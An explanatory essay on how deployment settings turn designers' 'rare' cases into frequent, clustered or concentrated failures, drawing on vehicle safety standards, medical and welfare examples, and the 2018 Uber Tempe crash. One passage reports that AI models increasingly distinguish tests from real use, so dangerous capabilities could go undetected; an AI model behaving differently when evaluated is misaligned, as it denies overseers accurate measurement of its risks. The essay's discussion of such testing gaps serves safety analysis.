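# How deployment environments create failures that AI training and testing missed

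## What designers mean by a rare case

A car is unlikely to encounter a traffic signal without power on any one trip. But during a city-wide power cut, most trips include at least one dark signal, and many include several. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power cut in San Francisco.

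Designers of automated systems have to decide which situations to prepare for thoroughly and which to set aside as rare. They usually decide before the system is deployed, using existing data or experts' estimates. The deployment environment is the physical, institutional and social setting in which the system works, including the people who act in it. This environment can produce the set-aside situations regularly, all at once, or repeatedly for the same people. The system can then fail often even though every test its designers ran was accurate.

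Evidence on this comes from three fields. Automated vehicles have to handle whatever situations arise from roads, timetables and other drivers. Medical AI is used on patients whose mix differs between hospitals and changes over time. Welfare agencies use automated systems to check claims and look for fraud, and several of these systems use simple rules or data matching rather than machine learning. They are still relevant to AI because their designers also had to decide which claimants' circumstances counted as unusual, and a learned model in the same office would process claims from the same people.

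### Where the label comes from

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect training data, such as labeled camera images or past patient records, and adjust a model until its outputs fit the data. They then evaluate the model on a test set, a collection of examples they kept out of training. In both collections, a few kinds of situation usually supply most of the examples, while a very large number of other kinds appear only a few times each or never. These rare kinds are called the long tail because they form a long, thin tail on a graph that orders the kinds from most to least common.

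A case can be rare in the sense that the training data contain few examples of it, which gives the model little to learn from. If the test set contains few examples, the results reveal little about how well the model handles the case. For example, if a test set of 10,000 intersections includes five with dark signals, a model that gets only those five wrong still scores 99.95 percent. Getting all five right is also weak evidence, because five successes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate at dark signals as high as 45 percent. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) argues more generally that scores on fixed datasets conceal local failures.

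Designers can also exclude a case by declaring a system fit only for certain conditions. These are its operating limits, which the vehicle industry calls the operational design domain, and the designers are not officially responsible for anything outside them. The developers of a highway-only system, for example, need not count city traffic signals that have lost power. This works only as long as the vehicle can stay inside its limits. Sudden fog or a police diversion can put a car outside them in moments, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues for requiring an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces a vehicle out at short notice.

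An analyst may also just rate the case as unlikely. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a review for the US road-safety regulator, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) points out that experts often estimate these probabilities subjectively when they lack valid statistics, and that the main vehicle standard recommends doing so. People are poor at predicting rare events, and their estimates shift with how easily an event comes to mind and how vividly someone has described it. Historical figures are not a safe substitute, because the design and the setting may have changed.

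People tend to conflate these meanings of "rare". Hodge and colleagues define an edge case as a statistical outlier that seldom occurs in normal operation and lies on the boundary of the operating limits. But how often a condition occurs doesn't determine whether it falls within those limits. Snow may fall every week of the winter and still be outside a car's limits, and an unlit traffic signal may be well within them even if the car encounters one only once a year.

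All of this describes datasets, documents and opinions, which may not match the place where the system will work. This mismatch is called distribution shift, a term that covers any difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. A shift can occur without anything new appearing. If traffic signals fail ten times as often in a new city as they did in the training data, the distribution has shifted, even if every dark signal looks like those in that data.

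### Exposure, failure and severity

Safety engineers usually combine frequency and harm by multiplying them:

expected harm = exposure × conditional failure rate × severity

Exposure is how often a system or person encounters a given situation, measured per mile, patient, claim or other unit of use. The conditional failure rate is the share of those encounters in which the system fails. Severity is how much harm a failure does, in whatever unit suits the case.

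If a taxi fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and one trip in 10,000 meets a dark traffic signal, the fleet has one encounter a day, or 365 a year. If the car stalls in one encounter out of a hundred and blocks a lane for ten minutes each time, the fleet has 3.65 stalls a year, or about 37 minutes of blocked lane. A designer who saw that figure would reasonably spend the engineering budget on something else.

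*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines the exposure term as the expected number of encounters with a kind of scenario per hour of driving, and proposes estimating it by counting occurrences in recorded driving data. The method assumes that the data was recorded under the conditions that the operating limits specify.

### The exposure classes of ISO 26262

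Two standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, shape this reasoning in the vehicle industry. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops responding. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard on early design, explicitly excludes how well a system performs when nothing has broken.

An analyst working under ISO 26262 pairs each hazard with an operating situation and gives the pair three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with higher ratings for harm that the driver or other people would find harder to avoid. Exposure has five classes: E0 ("incredible"), E1 (very low probability), E2 (low), E3 (medium) and E4 (high). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018)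 describes the two ends of this scale as "almost never" and "very frequently," and notes that standard industry tables provide suitable ratings for many situations. Together, the three ratings determine how strict the design requirements are, from level A up to level D. Below A, the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough.

A low exposure class can mean that a potentially fatal hazard no longer formally counts as a safety issue. Van Eikema Hommes describes a driver who leaves the highway by a curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. On a tight curve, the front radar may not let the system slow down safely, and the car may run into the one ahead. The severity is S3, the highest, but the standard's own examples rate leaving by a ramp at E2 and the loss of a driver-assistance function at C0 or C1, so the hazard falls below level A. With a controllability of C1,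 it would have reached level B if the ramp had been rated E4. The standard does require analysts to give a hazard the level of its worst operating situation, so another situation might still raise it. For cases without valid statistics, Van Eikema Hommes advises rating on severity alone, which is the same as assuming an exposure of 100 percent.

ISO 26262 has an analyst assume that a situation has one frequency, that somebody knows it at least roughly, and that this frequency applies to the vehicles in question.

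### The four areas of ISO 21448

A dark traffic signal falls under the second standard, ISO 21448, because nothing in the car has broken. The standard covers hazards that arise from a sensor's limits or a gap in the specification while every component works as intended. Engineers call this subject "safety of the intended functionality," or SOTIF.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the designers know about them and whether the system can handle them safely. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) describes the four resulting areas, using the standard's 2019 forerunner. Area 1 holds known, safe scenarios. Area 2 holds known, unsafe ones, which the manufacturer is supposed to move to area 1 by redesigning the system or restricting its use. Area 3 holds unknown, unsafe scenarios. Manufacturers look for these through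 structured brainstorming, simulation and road tests, and each one they find moves to area 2. Industry experts interviewed for the paper agreed that area 3 will probably never be empty, and the scenarios left in it contribute to the system's residual risk. Area 4 holds unknown, safe scenarios, and the process includes no search for them.

Each area comes with an assumption about the world. Putting a scenario in area 1 assumes that a countermeasure that worked in testing will keep working in whatever numbers and combinations the scenario later occurs. Restricting use, the quick remedy for area 2, assumes that conditions will allow the vehicle to stay within the restriction. For area 3, the analyst has to argue that the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small" (the standard's wording, quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023), and that argument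 is only as good as the match between test roads and real ones. Leaving area 4 alone assumes that its harmless scenarios will stay harmless.

The diagram counts kinds of scenario. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cites a warning in ISO 21448 that the size of an area shows how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they pose. The usual translation of the diagram into machine-learning terms has a related gap. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as examples of unknown, unsafe scenarios, and inputs outside the operating limits as examples of known, unsafe ones. A dark signal that cars handle well one at a time fits neither description. It belongs in area 1, and the diagram doesn't show that cars might meet a thousand of them at once.

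Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that the standard's first screening leaves out exposure and keeps every hazard whose severity and controllability are both above zero, so a hazard cannot be dismissed at this stage for being rare. They consider this a step backward from ISO 26262 and want a reason for it. The sorting is also not final, because manufacturers must define a way to monitor the system in the field. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarizes this requirement. Frequency matters later, when a manufacturer sets a numerical limit on harm and has to show that the system stays under it.

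### What the multiplication takes for granted

Exposure enters the formula as one number, so it has to be an average, and someone has to choose which vehicles to average over. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) explicitly gives exposure as rates, or shares of driving time, "for a typical vehicle." Such an average can hide high exposure for particular vehicles. In a study of automated transit buses for the US Federal Transit Administration, analysts noted that a steep hill is a low-exposure condition for cars in general, but a bus with one on its route may climb it on every run. They still rated exposure from national averages because they had no particular route to work from.

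The average also depends on the system. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cautions that exposure figures from human driving may not fit automated vehicles, which can drive differently. Putze and colleagues raise the same problem with a worked example in an annex to ISO 21448, which treats several of its probabilities as already "known from field data." They observe that if a car's route planner chooses highways more often, the car will meet more trucks, so the planner partly determines the car's exposure to ice falling off a truck's roof.

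Then there is independence. The simplest way to model rare events is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at a constant average rate and do not influence one another. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) uses it for hazardous events per distance driven. The ISO 21448 annex uses it to work out how much testing is enough:

test effort = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ tolerable rate

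To be 95 percent confident that a dangerous behavior occurs no more than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours of driving in which it never occurs.

The imaginary taxi fleet encounters an average of one dark signal a day. Under the same model, it should encounter ten or more in a single day about once in 25,000 years, but a power cut can produce hundreds in an afternoon.

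If all 365 of the year's encounters fall on one afternoon, the yearly exposure is unchanged, and the formula still returns 3.65 stalls and 37 minutes as long as the conditional failure rate stays at one in a hundred. But the stalls now come within hours of each other on neighboring streets, and one blocked lane can trap the cars held up behind another. If the cars also depend on the same limited source of help, the failure rate will change. The average is also the same if the encounters are spread evenly over the year but all happen at one badly wired junction. If that junction is the only way out of a particular street, the residents of that street face every blocked lane. Statisticians can correct for clustered and uneven encounters, but an analyst has to suspect the clustering before applying a correction.

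People in medicine and welfare make the same calculation under other names. A validation study runs a diagnostic model on the records of a chosen group of patients and reports its error rates. A hospital that uses those rates to predict its own errors assumes that its mix of patients roughly matches the study's. Suppose a model misreads half the scans that show a surgical implant. If such scans made up 1 percent of the study, they added half a percentage point to the overall error rate, which is easy to overlook. On a ward where they make up 40 percent of scans, they add 20 points.

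In a benefit pilot, an agency tries a system on some of its claimants for a few months and uses the results to forecast how it will perform on the full caseload. If the system wrongly flags someone for suspicion or suspension in 2 percent of monthly checks, the forecast for 100,000 claimants is 2,000 wrong flags a month. The pilot's 2 percent rate would be the same whether those flags fell on different people each month or always on the same 2,000, whose pay dates or addresses never fit the form.

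## When the environment makes rare cases common

A claimant whose pay dates never fit the form will get wrong flags every month until someone changes the form or the claimant changes jobs.

There is no standard name for situations like this. "Environment-generated tail" is a descriptive label for a set of situations that meets three conditions:

- The designers treated the situations as rare.
- A lasting feature of the deployment environment produces them.
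- Their actual pattern differs from the independent average that the designers assumed. They come more often, in clusters, or repeatedly to the same people.

A decision to treat a situation as rare usually leaves a record, such as a rating table or a count of test cases, so an outsider can check the decision. A situation nobody thought of is also treated as rare, because leaving it out of the analysis has the same effect as rating its probability at zero.

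A feature of the environment is lasting if it will still be there to produce the next case. Examples include street layouts, school bells, pay cycles and a hospital's referral habits. An aging power grid also counts because it may fail every few months, even though each power cut is over in hours.

Designers who use an independent average assume that a situation occurs at a certain rate and that one encounter gives no information about when, where or to whom the next will happen. Either assumption can be wrong. If a lasting feature of the environment produces the situation as often and as scattered as the designers assumed, their forecast was right and there is no environment-generated tail.

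All of these conditions can hold without the system failing. A fleet may encounter hundreds of dark traffic signals in an afternoon and handle every one. The tail consists of the situations the system encounters, and the harm also depends on how well the system handles them.

### What testing can measure

The overall failure rate in a given environment is a sum:

P(failure | environment) = Σ P(situation | environment) × P(failure | situation)

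P means probability, the vertical bar means "given," and Σ means the sum over all situations. Each use must fall into exactly one situation. P(situation | environment) is exposure, as a share of all uses. P(failure | situation) is the conditional failure rate.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies a sum of this form to image-recognition models. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the chance of a wrong answer in each cell, and weights each estimate by the "operational profile," a software engineering term for how people will actually use a program. Putze and colleagues propose a longer version for vehicles, in which each term follows one chain from a triggering condition to an injury. Because some chains may overlap, adding their probabilities gives an upper limit on the probability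 of harm. They criticize the worked example in ISO 21448 for following a single chain instead of adding up all of them.

Suppose a car fails at 1 in 100,000 working traffic signals and at 1 in 100 dark ones. It would fail at about 1.1 signals per 100,000 in a city where 1 signal in 10,000 is dark, and at about 11 per 100,000 in a city where 1 in 100 is dark. The car fails ten times as often in the second city, but a test track would give the same results for both cities because the car's failure rate at each kind of signal hasn't changed.

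Testing mostly helps estimate the conditional failure rate, which is how often a system fails when a given situation occurs. Engineers on a track can switch off a traffic signal a hundred times and count the failures, but because they chose the number of trials, the test doesn't show how often real signals go dark. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* explicitly separates the failure rate from exposure, which is how often a scenario occurs. Its method takes exposure as an input "calculated externally" and stores it as a label on each scenario.

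Someone still has to do that external calculation. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) warns that the probabilities can vary by country and that the data behind them may not be public. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), analysts would have to learn a completely new way to read crash data, weather records and road-maintenance reports, and dependencies between triggers make the task harder still.

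A test on a random sample of future use would estimate the whole sum at once. Zhao and colleagues assume such a sample in their demonstration, but they caution that developers normally collect "balanced" data so that a model learns every category well. Balanced data is good for estimating conditional failure rates but useless for estimating exposure.

The same issue comes up with language models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a method that runs the same prompts through a model many times, measures how often the answers are unsafe, and multiplies that rate by the expected number of queries to forecast failures after release. This calculation is sound for users whose prompts resemble the test prompts. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations should therefore measure exposure rather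 than leave it for a later correction.

Tests can also get the conditional failure rate wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This problem is separate from exposure, which would still be unknown if every model behaved identically in tests and in real use.

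The formula also has a weakness of its own, which is that it assumes the failure rate in a named situation is the same everywhere. A car at a dark traffic signal is more likely to fail when 200 cars are waiting for the same remote adviser than when the adviser is free to help. To account for this, the analyst has to think of the queue beforehand and enter the two cases as separate situations.

Changing how often a system encounters a hazard is sometimes easier than changing the system. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) describes fields such as transport and health care as hazardous by nature, but adds that people can sometimes change how often they are exposed to the hazard. For example, a city can fix a dangerous junction without changing the cars that use it.

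### Four patterns

Suppose a million people each ring an automated phone line ten times a year, and the speech-recognition software cannot make out a caller while a train is passing. Trains drown out 1 call in 1,000, or 10,000 calls a year. If the noise is equally likely on every call, the chance that a given person meets it at least twice in a year is

1 − 0.999^10 − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999^9 ≈ 0.0000448

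which comes to about 45 people in the million.

Now suppose that only the 1 percent of callers who live beside the track ever hear a train, and that they hear one in 1 call out of 10. The average is still 1 call in 1,000. For each of these 10,000 people, the chance of meeting the noise at least twice is

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.264

or about 2,640 people.

| Number of people who meet the noise | Spread evenly | Concentrated on 1 percent |
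|---|---|---|
| At least once | 9,955 | 6,510 |
| At least twice | 45 | 2,640 |
| At least three times | fewer than 1 | 700 |

This is concentration, the uneven spread of a situation over people or places. A test that leaves out the callers who live by the track will never include a train. The company can easily leave them out by recruiting its testers at a downtown office or running its pilot in a town without a railway. Even a random sample of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including nobody who lives by the track. A much larger random sample would include some, but the analysts would have to count failures per person to notice anything odd, because the failure rate per call would match their forecast.

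Cases that share a trigger happen at around the same time. Suppose the noise comes from sirens that the whole region tests at noon on the first Monday of each month. The 10,000 spoiled calls then arrive in twelve batches of about 830. The human staff who take over failed calls could manage 27 a day, if the calls were spread evenly, but not 830 over one lunch hour, so callers with other problems would have to wait too. The sociologist Charles Perrow described the general mechanism in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of high-risk technologies. Because the environment affects many parts of a system together, he wrote, it can be "a source of failure that is common for many components."

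Cases can also reach a system because someone removes a safeguard that kept them out. Imagine that a human operator once answered every call and asked trackside callers to wait for the train to pass before putting them through. The developers trained the software on recordings that began after the transfer, so the recordings contain hardly any train noise. When the company lets the operator go, the noise reaches the software, even though the trains and callers haven't changed. Nothing in the recordings showed that anybody was filtering the calls. Perrow noticed a related habit among designers, who may see a safety margin in "fortuitous safety devices" and neglect to install even obvious ones of their own.

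Feedback occurs when using a system changes the cases it receives or the data it later learns from. Callers the software misunderstands will call again from the same kitchen, which raises the share of noisy calls. If the company trains the next version only on calls the software understood, train noise will become even rarer in the data while becoming more common in actual calls. Removing the operator increases the system's exposure to rare cases once, but feedback can keep increasing it for as long as people use the system.

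One environment can produce several patterns together. Trackside callers already suffer from concentration, and a signaling fault that leaves a dozen trains idling outside their windows adds a common trigger. Separating the patterns is still useful because they need different remedies. Recruiting trackside testers would reveal the concentration but wouldn't help with 830 simultaneous calls.

### Bad luck, shift, attack and misuse

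A meteorite strike on a delivery robot is ordinary bad luck, and the robot's designers were right to treat it as rare. No street or timetable attracts meteorites, and a strike on one robot doesn't make a strike on another more likely. But luck can look like a pattern. With the noise spread evenly, chance alone gave 45 people two or more bad calls. Those 45 would have no address or habit in common, and next year's 45 would almost all be different people.

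A street by a river floods every spring. If the designers took their flood risk from a national average, the robots on that street face an environment-generated tail. They would not face one if the designers had listed the street as off limits from March to May and the robots could reliably stay away, even though the water would be just as deep. A flood that comes once in a century is harder to classify. It fits the description of a common trigger, because the floodplain is a lasting feature and the flood would put every robot in the district under water on the same day. But a fleet that runs for ten years has only about a 10 percent chance of encountering such a flood. The designers could reasonably accept that risk if they had considered losing the whole fleet and not just one robot.

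Distribution shift and this problem overlap, but each can occur without the other. If a supplier changes a camera and every picture comes out slightly bluer, the data have shifted but no rare situation has become common. On the phone line, a rare situation can be common for some callers without any shift in the calls overall. The developers could test the software on a perfectly random sample of calls, with a train in the background of 1 in 1,000, exactly as in use. They still couldn't tell from the recordings that the same people keep making the noisy calls.

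A prankster puts a traffic cone on the hood of a driverless car to make it stop. A single case is a deliberate attack that nothing about the street explains. But if students leaving the same bar do it every Friday, the bar's closing time predicts the next case fairly well, and the company can treat the corner as it would a badly wired junction. Malicious acts can therefore be a predictable part of an environment. Past frequency is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will do, however, because the attacker will switch to another weakness as soon as the company fixes the first.

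Similarly, some misuse is malicious and some results from the environment. A caller might impersonate a neighbor to get into the neighbor's account. Another caller, whose card never arrived, might choose "lost card" because the menu has no option for that problem. The designers didn't intend this use either, but the caller means no harm, and a district with unreliable mail will keep producing such callers.

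The clearest case is a sidewalk that ends halfway along a road, forcing pedestrians into the traffic lane. The designer of a self-driving car may classify walking in the lane as misconduct, and a national dataset may contain few examples of it. But on that road it happens every time someone walks to the bus stop, because of the road's layout rather than bad luck or an attack on the car.

### Earlier versions of the idea

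Researchers have known most parts of this idea for decades under other names. In *Sorting Things Out*, a book about classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) discuss how a count turns into a label. They argue that every category favors one point of view and silences another, and that this is unavoidable but dangerous. Whatever fits no category goes into a residual one, such as "other" or "none of the above." In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) describes the official list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which has 77 groups labeled "not elsewhere classified." Statisticians put an occupation in one of these groups if too few people hold it. Under that rule, prime minister is a residual occupation, and a similar rule for diseases would hide a few cases of bubonic plague.

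Star also warns that residual answers in a large study can concentrate in one area and make all the data from that area statistically useless. For example, "other" may be a small category nationally but the main answer in one town.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, explain how designers lose sight of the setting in the first place. Computer scientists simplify problems by abstraction: they describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues identify five traps that this habit sets for researchers who try to make machine learning fair:

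- The framing trap is to model the software without the people who act on its output. A guarantee about a tool that scores defendants for judges can fail if the judges follow its advice only some of the time.
- The portability trap is to move a tool to a new social setting as if the setting made no difference.
- The formalism trap is to treat a contested idea such as fairness as a formula.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behavior once the tool arrives.
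- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer has to be a technology.

The paper illustrates portability with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French-designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how a village might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Those are lasting features of a place, and no test in France would have revealed them. The ripple effect trap largely overlaps with feedback.

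Selbst and colleagues would probably say that the sum over situations leaves out too much social context. They criticize statistical methods for adapting a model to a new setting because these methods represent the whole social context as a shift in the data. The criticism is fair, because a table of situations and frequencies can show how often defendants miss a court hearing but not whether missing one is mostly a sign of being poor, which they think a designer should find out. The sum is useful for counting encounters once people have agreed on what a failure is.

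In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) applied this line of thought to a job-recommendation system for public employment services. They examined the requirements in the tender, the document that invites companies to bid, and traced how its omissions affected the algorithm, the daily work, the organization and the surrounding institutions. A buyer can therefore determine which situations count as unusual before any developer has trained a model.

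In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, when a system misbehaved or a person abused it. They propose adding a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

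Their notion is much wider than an environment-generated tail and includes arms races and labor markets. One of their examples shows the difference. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors. This pressure was structural, but it came from inside the company and the market, and it changed how the car responded to pedestrians without affecting how many it met.

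Perrow is the oldest of these sources and in some ways the furthest from this topic. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to explain accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways no designer anticipated and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop it. He called these accidents "normal" because such systems cannot avoid them, but the accidents are rare, and he insisted that the word was "not a statement of frequency." The unusual cases that a deployment environment generates are closer to the opposite, because they are frequent, often simple, and caused by the system's surroundings.

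*Normal Accidents* describes how the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The depth on the charts dated from a time of high water, and nobody had corrected it for the seasons when the river runs lower. Oil leaked into the pump room and then the engine room, where it exploded. No one could have been expected to foresee the oil's route through the ship, but low water was a normal part of the year.

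Perrow concluded that people should abandon some technologies or redesign them completely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backup parts. Designers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every scenario, just as lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. This matters for the rare cases that an environment produces, because designers will never list them all. For example, a phone line that lets any struggling caller switch to the keypad will help people who live beside train tracks, even if nobody at the company has thought of trains.

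### Whether every failure is environmental

With enough hindsight, an analyst can find something in the deployment environment that contributed to any failure. If that were enough to say the environment created the failure, the concept would apply to every failure and so would have no explanatory value. Related ideas have the same problem. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that no accident-free record, however long, can rule out a future normal accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

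The three conditions exclude many failures. A medical model that misreads ordinary fractures in an ordinary clinic doesn't qualify, because its designers prepared for that task. Neither does a memory fault that crashes one car in a million at random, because the fault doesn't depend on the street the car is on. The bluer camera and the meteorite are also excluded.

A claim that the environment makes rare cases common can also be tested and found false. If the railway causes failed calls, trackside callers should have more of them next month than other callers, and the same software should do better in a town without trains. In the two-city example, the entire tenfold difference came from exposure. If the cities had had the same share of dark signals, the difference would have needed another explanation.

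Checking such a claim takes data from places where nothing went wrong. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow complains that investigators blame both of two conditions they find at the scene of an accident, while nobody looks at the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. An analyst who studies only the failed calls could make the same mistake with the railway. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, but they point out that including every person and thing around a tool would destroy the benefit of abstraction, so the analyst needn't model the whole town. For the phone line, call records and a map of the track would be a reasonable start.

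An analyst can still abuse the definition, because any situation is rare if described narrowly enough, for instance as a cyclist in a red jacket on a wet Tuesday. The best protection is to use the categories the designers wrote down before the failure.

It also leaves open how far a pattern has to depart from the independent average, which no real environment matches exactly. A workable threshold is a departure large enough that the designers would have decided differently if they had known about it. If 45 people had repeated failures, a company might apologize to them and leave the phone line as it is, but 2,640 people would be a good reason to add the keypad. If the designers kept no record of their reasons, an outsider can only guess what they would have done.

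## Roads, school timetables and other drivers

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, obtained the car's data and a description of its software, so outsiders can know what the designers had prepared for. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

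The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph on a fixed test route. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. Later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
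|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
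| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

She was walking across the road, but the software missed this because of how it predicted movement. It combined each object's past positions with a goal typical of the object's class. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no history.

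The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held off braking for a full second. Uber had designed this delay for situations that called for very hard braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer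 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly blame competition for this, but Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB technical reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

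### Who crosses the road, and where

All of that is about how the car responded to a person in the road. How often it would meet one depended on the road and the people who used it.

The crash site was beside a landscaped median 71 feet wide, and a large X of red brick across the median looked like a footpath. Four signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but the nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south. At the NTSB's request, the city counted people along about 500 feet of the road for a day that June and recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, even though there was no sidewalk. A nearby concert probably raised the count, and the count doesn't show how many people crossed the road.

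Uber's own staff are a better source. The operators told investigators that they met people crossing away from crosswalks, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber also trained its operators for this on a closed course, using motorized dummies that stepped out in front of the car, but it had left the situation out of its software. By the time of the crash, its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If they met someone crossing away from a crosswalk on only one trip in a hundred, that would be about 500 encounters.

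Leaving such a case to the operator is defensible as long as the operator is watching. But five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. As with the operator on the phone line, cutting the crew removed a safeguard, because each car had one fewer person to notice pedestrians.

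Crossing the road away from a crosswalk fits the definition of an environment-generated tail. The designers made no provision for it, a city's layout and its residents' habits keep producing it, and test drivers met it often enough to need training. The evidence about the brick path is weaker, because investigators could not establish how the woman had reached the median, and crash records for that stretch showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks and added signs facing people on the median, evidently to stop them walking there. The path is therefore a plausible reason for people to cross at that spot, but this doesn't prove that it was why the woman crossed there.

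The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross, which methamphetamine may have affected, as contributing causes. It did not list the median. These findings are compatible with calling the situation environmental, because the definition concerns whether Uber should have expected the encounter, not who was to blame for the result.

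After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian anywhere might be trying to cross. The new version also kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. When Uber resumed testing that December, it limited the driving to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

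### Work clothes and wheelchairs

Clothing rules can also determine what a car's sensors encounter. In the United States, federal rules require people working on highways to wear high-visibility clothing with material that reflects headlights back toward the driver. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published tests of how this clothing affects automatic emergency braking. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) cites the institute's earlier finding that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but make almost no difference on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

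The researchers drove three small SUVs at 25 mph toward a dummy that crossed the track at a right angle. They varied the dummy's clothing and ran the tests under three levels of lighting: none, 10 lux, and the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends for a crosswalk. As Zino, in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports, the results differed greatly between cars:

- The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs.
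- The Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88 percent.
- The Subaru Forester avoided it in every run but one.

Reflective strips help human drivers notice road workers, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down at all when the dummy wore them. The cars' automatic braking is meant to be a backup for drivers who notice too late.

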